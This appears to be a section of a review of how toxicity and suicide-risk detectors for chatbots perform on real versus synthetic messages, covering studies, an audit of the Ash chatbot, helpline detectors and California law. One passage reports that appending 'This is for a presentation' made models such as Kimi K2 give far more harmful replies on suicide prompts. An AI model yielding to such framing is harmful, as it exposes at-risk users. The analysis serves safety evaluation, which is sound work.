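Companies also use classifiers to find hate, threats, abuse and other harmful text in conversations with chatbots. Developers train them on much the same mixture of generated text, testers' messages and social media posts as they use for crisis detectors. Researchers have tested these classifiers on real users' messages more often than they have crisis detectors, and some have trained a matching classifier on such messages for comparison.

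### Failures on messages to chatbots

In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested toxicity classifiers on messages that people typed to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. Of the 10,166 opening messages in their collection, 7.1% are toxic. Google's Perspective tool marked the messages least likely to be toxic as non-toxic, and four researchers labelled the rest.

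The standard tools missed most of the toxic messages. OpenAI's moderation model of the time caught 11.7% of them, and Perspective caught 2.7%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to differences in how people write. People on social media state their views directly, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so the harmful part of a message may be inside a friendly request.

Perspective's 2.7% understates how well it performed, because that figure comes from its recommended cut-off of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers used a cut-off of about 0.04 to clear messages before labelling. This missed one of 48 toxic messages in a trial sample, and later cleared about 60% of messages in the first round of labelling. Perspective therefore ranked toxic messages above most harmless ones, but its usual threshold was far too high for chatbot messages.

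Lin and colleagues also trained the same small language model, RoBERTa, on different collections and tested each version on the Vicuna messages.

| Training text | Recall | Share of flags that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, written by a language model | 61% | 20% | 31% |
| Jigsaw, online comments | 19% | 57% | 28% |
| RealToxicityPrompts, text from the web | 68% | 37% | 48% |
| ConvAbuse, messages to earlier chatbots | 47% | 60% | 52% |
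| All six older collections combined | 37% | 50% | 43% |
| ToxicChat itself | 69% | 76% | 72% |

Training on the machine-written collection and on the online comments gave almost the same F1, although one classifier flagged far too many messages and the other far too few. Messages to earlier chatbots gave a higher F1 on average, but the scores varied so much between training runs that these messages may be no better as training data than text from the web. Training on ToxicChat itself gave a much higher F1 than any of these, probably in part because the same people had labelled the training and test messages by the same rules.

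Training on real text also failed in a study of self-harm. In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren (2025) trained a BERT-based detector on 40,000 Reddit posts. They labelled posts from SuicideWatch as self-harm and posts from a forum for teenagers as harmless. On further posts from the same two forums, the detector caught 96% of the self-harm posts and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the others.

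Zhang and Ren then ran the detector on 20,000 entries from internal chatbot logs, which contain both users' prompts and the models' replies. They kept only entries on which all five human labellers agreed. Recall fell from 96% to 36%. The published rates imply that 89 entries were true cases and that the detector caught 32 of them, with 74 false alarms.

The detector's recall was lower on the logs than on Reddit, but so was its false positive rate (0.37%, against 1.77%). Zhang and Ren, by contrast, say that detectors like this become almost unusable in practice because they block so many harmless requests. Only 30% of the detector's flags on the logs were right, because true cases were so rare. If its recall and false positive rate had stayed at their Reddit levels, it would have caught about 85 cases and raised about 350 false alarms, and only 19% of its flags would have been right. Since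 the detector flagged less of everything on the logs, a lower threshold might have recovered some of the lost recall, but the paper reports no such test.

The detector was trained entirely on posts from real Reddit users but did not work elsewhere, so authentic text alone was not enough. The forum labels were also a poor match for the task, which was to find text that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. A post may express despair without doing any of these, and a chatbot's reply can do all three when nobody is in distress.

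### Retraining on false alarms

To reduce false alarms, Zhang and Ren collected log entries that the detector had wrongly flagged and added them to the training data as a third class, "neutral". They also built a version with two classes, SuicideWatch posts and logged false alarms, leaving out the teenagers' posts. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Detector | True cases caught, of 89 | False alarms | Share of flags that were right |
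|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 | 74 | 30% |
| Three classes | 83 | 18 | 82% |
| Two classes | 85 | 28 | 75% |

The drop in false alarms is expected from this training. The rise in recall from 36% to 93% is much harder to explain, because the added examples were all text that the detector should ignore. Perhaps the original detector had learned to distinguish despair from teenage chatter, and harder negative examples forced it to learn more about self-harm itself. Recall may also have risen because some test entries were in the training data. Zhang and Ren don't report whether they kept the two sets of logs apart.

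The improvement also seems not to have carried over to other data. On ToxicChat and a public test set from OpenAI, the retrained detectors had high accuracy but low recall and precision. Zhang and Ren blame those test sets, which contain few self-harm cases and some doubtful labels. They may be right, but detectors that had adapted to one company's logs would also produce this result.

The remedy requires a lot of real traffic. If the three classes were equal in size, the neutral class had about 13,000 entries. At the original false positive rate, finding that many would mean running the detector on more than three million log entries.

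*Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem in small classifiers that IBM built for other harms. IBM used language models to write training examples where real ones were scarce, as with prejudice against people with facial scars. When IBM offered the classifiers to staff on an internal site with more than 25,000 users, several raised many false alarms, including one for veiled hatred. The researchers added harmless news headlines to that classifier's training data and report promising early results. Headlines are easy to obtain, but real conversations might have helped more because headlines don't look much like messages to a chatbot.

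### Synthetic training that carried over

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result for synthetic training. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input as the model processes text. Because the model is already running to answer the user, a probe adds almost no computation. These probes are trained to detect "high-stakes" conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice, in which a chatbot's answer could have serious consequences.

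GPT-4o wrote all the training messages. It first invented pairs of situations in the same setting, one high-stakes and one not. In one pair, a teacher finds that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, while another teacher's class is losing interest in composting. GPT-4o then wrote messages that people in each situation might send, varying the tone, length and language. Its early attempts relied too much on telltale words, so the researchers removed the examples with the most obvious ones, leaving about 8,000 messages.

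The probe had an AUROC above 0.99 on further messages written by GPT-4o and averaged 0.916 on six datasets from other sources, a moderate drop. The drop matters more where false alarms must be rare. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model McKenzie and colleagues tested as an alternative detected 55%.

McKenzie and colleagues call five of the six collections "natural", meaning that people wrote them, and the sixth is synthetic. Not all of the five came from real situations, however. The mental health collection contains social media posts, and another contains doctors' medical reports. A third contains conversations between doctors and patients, but McKenzie and colleagues don't say whether these were recorded or staged. The Aya collection is red-team text, and the collection from Anthropic includes prompts meant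 to test a model's behaviour.

GPT-4o also labelled the test texts, so the scores partly measure how closely the probe matches GPT-4o's judgement of what counts as high-stakes. The researchers checked 20 texts from each collection and agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of them overall. They had also discarded every text that GPT-4o rated near the middle of the scale, so the tests contained only fairly clear cases. Half of these were high-stakes.

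The probes compared worst with the other methods on the mental health posts, which are the closest of the six collections to crisis messages. Nearly every other method beat them there. Unclear labels probably don't explain this, because McKenzie and colleagues agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of these posts, among the highest rates for any collection. The synthetic training messages can't be the whole explanation either, since several of the methods that did better were language models trained by the researchers on the same messages. Something about the probes must also have contributed, but the researchers say they don't know what.

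The researchers' examples of errors suggest that tone may be involved. In one post, the writer says that depression makes them want to kill themselves, then hopes readers will like their writing and thanks them. The paper lists this post as a false positive, which would mean that GPT-4o had labelled a statement about wanting to die as low-stakes. But the researchers may have meant that the probe missed the post, because they use it to show that polite or hopeful language confuses the probe, and such wording lowered the probe's scores in their other tests. A crisis detector that made either mistake would miss people who express distress politely.

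### Does it matter that a machine wrote the words?

Generated text can differ from genuine text in content and wording. Rewriting genuine text by machine should isolate the difference in wording, because the content stays roughly the same.

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, had language models rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan. OpenAI's moderation tool still flagged 184 of the rewrites. The researchers gave nine chatbots the originals and the rewrites as material for nine ordinary tasks, such as translation, and counted how many tasks led to a harmful response. GPT-5.2 responded harmfully in an average of 3.27 of the nine tasks with the originals and 3.20 with the rewrites. The largest difference for any model was 0.10, and the researchers found no significant difference.

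This is decent evidence that machine wording doesn't change how chatbots respond to harmful text, but much weaker evidence about detectors, because a pair was included only if the moderation tool flagged both versions of the post. The tool's recall on the 184 pairs was therefore necessarily 100%. The 16 discarded posts are more informative because they show that rewriting stopped the tool from flagging 8% of the posts, although some of those rewrites may really have been milder.

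Zhang and Ren found a much larger effect when they had a program paraphrase the Reddit posts in their test set. Recall fell from 96% to 70%, while the false positive rate hardly changed. They conclude that machine-written text differs from human text in ways that mislead the detector, but their own example suggests a simpler cause, which is that paraphrasing removed the evidence. The program cut a long post about loneliness to three sentences and dropped the lines about feeling alone and wanting a girlfriend, so a detector could easily miss it.

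Neither experiment tested the usual way of making synthetic crisis text, in which a language model generates the person's situation as well as the words. A rewrite of a real note about funeral money keeps that subject, which text generated from scratch might never include.

### Generated text for rare categories

In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, OpenAI's first published account of its moderation system, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe combining generated and real text when real cases are rare. They found self-harm content in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled. To get started, they had GPT-3 write examples from templates with randomly chosen details. One template is for a forum post in which a teenage girl describes a friend's self-harm, with some writing errors and the word "camera", but without the phrase "self-harm".

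Annotators labelled messages from real traffic that a first model had scored as harmful, messages with uncertain scores and a random selection. This active learning procedure raised the share of self-harm content in the labelled samples from 0.09% to 1.85%. Where a category was still too rare, GPT-3 generated more examples in imitation of real ones, and people labelled those too. Adding these examples improved the model, but adding a much larger amount of generated text with automatic labels made it worse.

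The table shows how well different versions of the model detected self-harm in real traffic, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve. This is roughly the average share of flags that are correct as the threshold falls and the model catches more cases. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about the base rate.

| Labelled training text | Ordinary training | With 100,000 unlabelled user messages |
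|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public texts | 0.063 | 0.281 |
| The same plus 69,000 synthetic texts | 0.086 | 0.296 |
| The same plus 60,000 real user messages | 0.621 | 0.632 |

The real messages made by far the biggest difference, but the small gain from synthetic text isn't a fair test of synthetic self-harm text. Most of the 69,000 synthetic examples seem to have been templates meant to stop the model treating any mention of an ethnic group as hateful. Markov and colleagues also did not report a version trained only on the real messages, so the table doesn't show whether synthetic text still helped once the real messages were included.

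Even unlabelled real messages can help, as the right-hand column shows. Markov and colleagues trained the model to avoid features that distinguish public text from user traffic, which is a practical attempt to shrink the distance term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. This method more than quadrupled the score for the model trained on public text, but the benefit almost vanished once labelled user messages were available.

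OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced a replacement for the 2022 model, built on GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the company still trains on de-identified real messages and targeted synthetic text, and still uses active learning and expert labels. The new model scores 0.841 for self-harm on public test data, compared with 0.807 for the 2022 model on what appears to be the same data. These scores don't show how well it works on users' conversations. The new model also has a category for people who say they are harming themselves or intend to, whereas the 2022 definition covered only graphic descriptions and support for self-harm.

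OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models that take a written policy and a text as input and classify whether the text falls under the policy, so developers do not have to train a separate classifier for each risk. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them to developers who have too few examples to train a good classifier. The developer then needs a description of distress instead of examples of it, but a mistaken idea of how suicidal people write can end up in the policy as easily as in a prompt for generating training text.

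### Model size, real negatives and place of use

Many of the detectors that failed on chatbot messages were small, but size explains only part of the pattern. McKenzie and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison because they trained different classifiers on the same synthetic messages. A classifier that used only word frequencies did far worse than the probe on the outside collections. Model size made little difference among probes, whose average AUROC was 0.887 on a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.913 on one with 27 billion and 0.916 on one with 70 billion.

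A large model has already been trained on a lot of human writing about danger and distress, so synthetic examples may only need to specify which category to look for. A small classifier has to learn more of the vocabulary from the examples, so it also learns their flaws. This would also explain why large models can do well without any examples. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives F1 scores of 79% and 80% on ToxicChat, compared with 72% for the small classifier that Lin and colleagues trained on ToxicChat itself, though the two teams may have used different parts of the collection. OpenAI also warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than these models.

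Real negatives, meaning ordinary messages from the service where the detector will run, are a promising addition to the training data because they are much easier to collect than real crisis messages. Zhang and Ren's results are the main evidence that they help, subject to the doubts described above. The probes also raised many false alarms on short remarks in the mental health collection, such as "What's the schedule?", and training on a modest number of ordinary chat messages might have prevented this.

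But combining real ordinary messages with synthetic crisis messages creates a new risk. A detector can score well by recognising the language model's style rather than distress, much as a grooming detector could learn to recognise adult volunteers. It would then miss real crisis messages, which lack that style. Adding synthetic ordinary messages should reduce this risk, since the style would then appear in both classes. MindGuard's training set had synthetic messages in both classes, but none of the studies above tested synthetic crisis messages with a mix of real and synthetic ordinary ones.

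Matching the training text to the setting where the classifier will be used has the most consistent support. Training on the kind of message found in that setting gave the best result for ToxicChat and by far the largest gain for OpenAI. In both cases, though, the new training data also followed the same labelling rules as the test data, and those rules can change which model does better. Markov and colleagues' model beat Perspective on text labelled by OpenAI's definitions, but Perspective was better at finding toxic comments in the Jigsaw collection.

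McKenzie and colleagues improved their probe by training it further on just 32 labelled texts from the collection they would test it on, half of them high-stakes. They also trained probes on the real texts alone, a comparison missing from Ghanadian and colleagues' study. Starting with synthetic messages worked better, even when 256 real texts were available, although the advantage shrank as real texts were added.

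OpenAI estimates that one message in 2,000 shows signs of suicidal thoughts. If half of the 32 examples must be true cases, a developer would have to read about 32,000 random messages to find the 16 needed. Active learning would find them much sooner. McKenzie and colleagues could not test whether a few real examples would fix the probe's trouble with mental health posts, because they had kept all of those posts for the final test.

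## Detectors in use with real people

A company whose chatbot is already in use can train a detector on its own users' messages instead of simulating them. Slingshot AI did this for Ash, its chatbot for mental health support. *Beyond Simulations*, by researchers from the company and two universities, reports an audit of 20,000 real conversations that shows how often the detector missed a user at risk.

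### The audit of Ash

Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot is trained to recognise risk and direct users to crisis services. Separately, a classifier reads what users write. Its first stage flags anything that might be relevant, and a language model then checks the flags and removes those it classifies as mistaken. If any flag remains, the app shows a banner with crisis resources. Slingshot trained the first stage on real usage, not on examples invented by developers.

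The researchers randomly drew 10,000 sessions each from September and December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language-model judge read each session four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. If the judge flagged a session that the classifier had not, two psychologists reviewed it, and a third settled disagreements. In September, one flag in four readings was enough to trigger a review. This produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep up with, so in December the researchers required three flags.

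| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as real risk the classifier missed | 45 | 35 |
| Of the confirmed misses, no crisis resources from the chatbot | 3 | 0 |
| Highest possible recall of the classifier | 87% | 82% |

The audit doesn't report the classifier's recall, but its counts give an upper limit. In September the classifier missed 45 true cases. Nobody checked how many of the 300 sessions it caught were true cases, so recall was at most 300 out of 345, or 87%. If only 200 of the 300 were true cases, it was 82%. The same calculation for December gives at most 156 out of 191, or 82%. Both limits apply only to sessions the judge flagged, and the table leaves out any risk that both the judge and the classifier missed.

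The current version of the paper adds a random sample of 600 sessions to look for such cases. Clinicians read these without seeing the judge's or the classifier's results, and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. The judge had flagged all six, along with five sessions in which the clinicians found no risk. With so few cases, the judge's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 100%. Slingshot used the judge for the audit, but the classifier triggers the banner, and the main results don't give the classifier's score on the six sessions.

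The sample allows a rough estimate of the classifier's recall. Six cases in 600 is 1%, which would mean about 200 true cases in the 20,000 sessions. Psychologists confirmed that the classifier missed 80, so it caught at most 120 of the 200, a recall of at most 60%. Six cases are a weak basis for an estimate, and recall could be as high as 82% if the true rate of risk is 2.2%, the top of its plausible range. But the ceilings in the table look too high, because all 456 of the classifier's detections could be right only if 2.7% of sessions contained a real risk, which is above that range.

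### What the chatbot caught

In 77 of the 80 sessions where the classifier missed a confirmed risk, the chatbot still gave the user crisis resources, usually the number of the US crisis line. The other three sessions all involved self-injury without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In another, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact somebody but gave no helpline. In the third, it talked the user out of self-harm without mentioning crisis services, and the user later left grateful feedback.

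*Beyond Simulations* reports a combined failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 sessions the judge flagged. But the paper defines the failure rate using only sessions with a confirmed risk, and psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800. The chatbot failed in 3.8% of the 80 confirmed-risk sessions that the classifier missed. The combined failure rate for sessions with a real risk would be 0.56% if all the classifier's detections were correct, and higher if some were not.

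One case shows why a chatbot can recognise risk that a detector misses. A user had invented a private code that used shapes and symbols for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for the level of risk. Black meant "intensely thinking of it" and red meant "about to do it". When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not flag it, but the chatbot interpreted it correctly and offered crisis resources. Neither real nor simulated training data could have included this user's code, so a detector would have needed the user's earlier explanation to interpret it.

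A detector can, however, learn shared codes from examples. The Telegram groups in *SuiChat-CN* use "salt" for a drug and "leave" for dying, and 37.6% of the high-risk samples contained only indirect signals of this kind. That share is probably too high, because the researchers calculated it with a reduced list of 52 explicit terms and 390 indirect ones, while their full list has 2,142 explicit terms. Still, someone writing simulated messages would have to know the slang to include it.

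Slingshot has an interest in the result. Four of the six authors work for the company, and a fifth, at New York University, received research funding from it. The transcripts are private, so outsiders can't check the labels. The abstract reports the judge's perfect score but omits the classifier's recall. However, the researchers published the counts that reveal the classifier's weakness, and they treated all three of the chatbot's lapses as failures, though they had an excuse for each.

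The audit also doesn't show whether training on real usage helped, because Slingshot did not train a second classifier on invented examples and run it on the same sessions. If Ash's classifier really finds only 60% of cases, a detector trained on good simulations might do no worse.

### Detectors trained on patients' and helpline users' messages

Other mental health services trained detectors on real messages before Slingshot did. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) cites two early examples. Crisis Text Line, a US helpline, reported 89% recall for its system. Xu and colleagues, using data from a counselling service, reached 87% recall, and 65% of their detector's flags were correct.

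Swaminathan and colleagues built a detector for Cerebral, a US company whose patients can message their clinicians online. A filter first looked for any of 275 worrying words and phrases, such as "feel terrible". A simple statistical model then scored the messages that contained at least one. The researchers trained the model on only 1,202 labelled messages, 32% of them crises, and ran the detector on all 102,471 messages that patients sent in October 2022. The crisis label covered suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence, thoughts of killing someone else and ambiguous messages such as "I need help".

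The published recall is 97.5%, and 66% of flags were right. But the recall counts only crises that passed the filter. The filter removed another four according to the paper's text, including a message with the phrase "tired of being alive", or 28 according to a table. Overall recall was therefore about 97% or 93%. Even these figures may be too high, because the researchers assumed that a message was harmless if neither the detector nor Cerebral's staff had reported it to the crisis team.

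Despite that doubt, this is strong evidence that a simple detector can work on genuine messages at their natural base rate. The detector was also useful in practice, because crisis specialists typically saw flagged messages within about ten minutes, whereas patients had previously waited more than nine hours on average for a response.

The same detector did much worse on an earlier test set of 481 messages. Its AUROC was 0.82 instead of 0.98, and at the chosen threshold it flagged 88% of the harmless messages. The harmless messages in this set all contained a worrying phrase, and some came from patients in the week before a crisis. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to these messages being harder to classify, which is convincing. They also report that randomly removing harmless messages from the October set lowered its AUROC to 0.82. That is puzzling, because random removal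 changes the base rate, which AUROC doesn't depend on.

Difficulty has the same effect on more recent detectors. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, 2025) used 1,348 sessions from krisenchat, a German helpline for young people. Three trained raters sorted the sessions into those with no suicidal thoughts, those with suicidal thoughts, and those at a more advanced stage, in which the person had considered a method, made plans or attempted suicide. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) used 3,309 chats from the Israeli helpline Sahar. All the chats involved suicide risk, but in 312 the danger seemed so immediate that volunteers and their supervisors brought in the police or child protection.

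| Service | What the detector had to tell apart | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebral, October 2022 | Crises from all other patient messages | 0.98 |
| krisenchat | Sessions without suicidal thoughts from the rest | 0.96 |
| krisenchat | The advanced stage from the rest | 0.87 |
| Cerebral, earlier test set | Crises from other worrying messages | 0.82 |
| Sahar | Imminent danger from other suicide risk | 0.69 |

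All of these detectors learned from genuine text, yet their scores range from nearly perfect to not much better than guessing. MindGuard achieved an AUROC of 0.98 with psychologists playing patients, which matches Cerebral's best result. This is weak evidence that the two detectors perform equally well, because using a different set of harmless messages can lower a detector's AUROC by 0.16. A fair comparison would require running both detectors on the same messages.

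The krisenchat scores are probably somewhat too high. Thomas and colleagues used test-set results to decide when to stop training. They also excluded very short sessions and replaced any comparison session that contained suicidal thoughts or severe self-harm, which removed some of the hardest cases. Sahar's score may understate what is possible, because its detector only counted phrases from a list. On the krisenchat data, a modern language model had an average AUROC of 0.89 across the three groups, compared with 0.77 for an older method.

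At Sahar, the detector found 49% of the imminent cases, and 47% of the cases it flagged were imminent. The most useful sign was talk of a specific plan. People who talked about emotional pain, symptoms of depression or being a burden on others were slightly less likely to be in imminent danger. These themes are prominent in simulated texts, and both the Los Angeles volunteers and GPT-3.5 wrote about being a burden. Such talk may still distinguish suicidal people from everyone else, but Levi-Belz and colleagues did not test this. Even so, a detector trained on simulated despair might score people in pain higher than someone calmly describing a plan.

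Some helplines have enough real text to train a detector on urgent cases alone. *Text Psychometrics* used Crisis Text Line conversations in which the service had called emergency services, with 1,750 for training and 206 for testing. Such a call is a stronger label than a reader's opinion of the text, because counsellors had asked the person about plans, access to means and timing. It still reflects a judgement about danger and does not prove that the person would have attempted suicide.

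Tests on simulated conversations can produce much higher scores. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, 2026) evaluated a monitor that uses GPT-5 with written instructions. Three clinicians wrote 100 conversations between users and an AI therapist, with instructions to make half of the risks subtle. The monitor found all 21 conversations in which the user showed signs of self-harm and raised no false alarms about self-harm in the other 79. GPT-5 is far more capable than Cerebral's model, so the perfect score may partly reflect real ability. But the test can't establish how well the monitor would work with real users, and Szoke calls for tests on real-world data.

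### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Anthropic has published results from testing Claude on real conversations, but the tests assessed Claude's replies, not the classifier that triggers the helpline banner. Users had shared the conversations, which involved suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, through a feedback button. Older Claude models had sometimes handled them badly, so Anthropic had newer models continue from the middle to see whether they would correct course. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%.

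On single synthetic messages with a clear risk, the same three models scored between 97% and 99%. Continuing a conversation that has already gone wrong is harder, so the gap can't be attributed to synthetic text. It still shows that models with near-perfect results on single messages can differ widely.

In its public protocol for suicide and self-harm risk, Anthropic says that it regularly evaluates and updates its detection systems, and that both observed and anticipated use inform its approach. The protocol doesn't describe the classifier's training data or give its recall or false positive rate.

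OpenAI discloses more about its moderation model, which is trained on real messages as well as synthetic ones, but the published scores don't show how well it works on ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's estimate that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts comes from real use, but it depends on the detection method, because missed cases lower it and uncorrected false alarms raise it.

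A general chatbot is also much harder to monitor than a mental health service. About 0.5% of patients' messages at Cerebral were crises, ten times the rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT. Cerebral's detector wrongly flagged only about 0.3% of harmless messages. If it had the same error rates on ChatGPT, about 15% of its flags would be right, compared with 66% at Cerebral.

### Users who write fiction

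People also use general chatbots to write stories and play roles. If a novelist drafts a character's suicide note with Claude, the text is simulated, even though it comes from a real user and nobody wrote it to train or test a detector. A detector used with real people therefore has to handle simulated crisis text as well as genuine distress.

Anthropic's classifier deliberately flags fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, so it doesn't have to distinguish fiction from real distress. The company's protocol also covers users who want to help someone else. Flagging fiction helps people who attribute their own thoughts to a character, and it barely inconveniences a novelist when the flag only produces a banner.

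A harmless explanation can also weaken a chatbot's own safeguards, which is another reason to flag such conversations. *Beyond Simulations* tested seven models with prompts about suicide and self-harm, followed by "This is for a presentation". A language model judged Ash's replies harmful 0.4% of the time before that sentence and 10% after it. For Kimi K2, the rate rose from 13% to 58%. The test used a presentation, not a story, but a fictional frame could have the same effect.

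Flagging fiction makes a detector's results harder to interpret, though. If flagging a novelist counts as correct, a detector could have high overall recall by catching nearly all the fiction while missing many people in distress. A company would need to report recall separately for fiction writers and people in distress to show how well its detector finds suicidal users.

A detector used to alert relatives or to send conversations to a human reviewer has to distinguish fiction from real distress, and training on simulated text could make this especially difficult. The simulated crisis examples come from a person or a model imagining someone who is suicidal, which is also what a novelist does. The detector might therefore recognise distress more reliably in fiction than in real conversations.

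Training on labelled examples of both fiction and distress could help, as it did with suicide notes. But a chatbot user's story may differ from a suicide note written for researchers, so developers would need fiction written by real users as well as examples of real distress. Ash and Cerebral's messaging service are for mental health care and presumably receive little fiction, so results from their detectors may overstate how well those detectors would work on a general chatbot.

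### What California requires

California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots signed in October 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for suicide and self-harm and to publish details of it. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made and what protocols they use to detect and respond to suicidal thoughts.

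The law requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". It doesn't define the phrase, set a minimum recall, require a test on real users or place conditions on training data. An operator could plausibly argue that a detector trained and tested on synthetic conversations complies, provided the conversations reflect published research on suicide. Anthropic's protocol doesn't mention the law. Its section headed "Evidence-based Methods" lists in-house expertise, outside partners, established frameworks and industry practice, but gives no measurements of the detector.

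The annual count of referrals won't reveal a weak detector, because a drop in recall barely changes the number of flags when crises are rare. A company that shows its crisis banner to novelists writing about suicide will report more referrals than one that doesn't, even if both have the same number of suicidal users.

A random sample like the one in the Ash audit would be more informative, because clinicians would also read conversations that the detector had not flagged. It would need to be much larger than 600 sessions. Estimating a recall of about 80% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 60 true cases. To find that many, clinicians would have to read about 6,000 sessions at the rate found on Ash, or about 120,000 messages at the rate OpenAI reports for ChatGPT.
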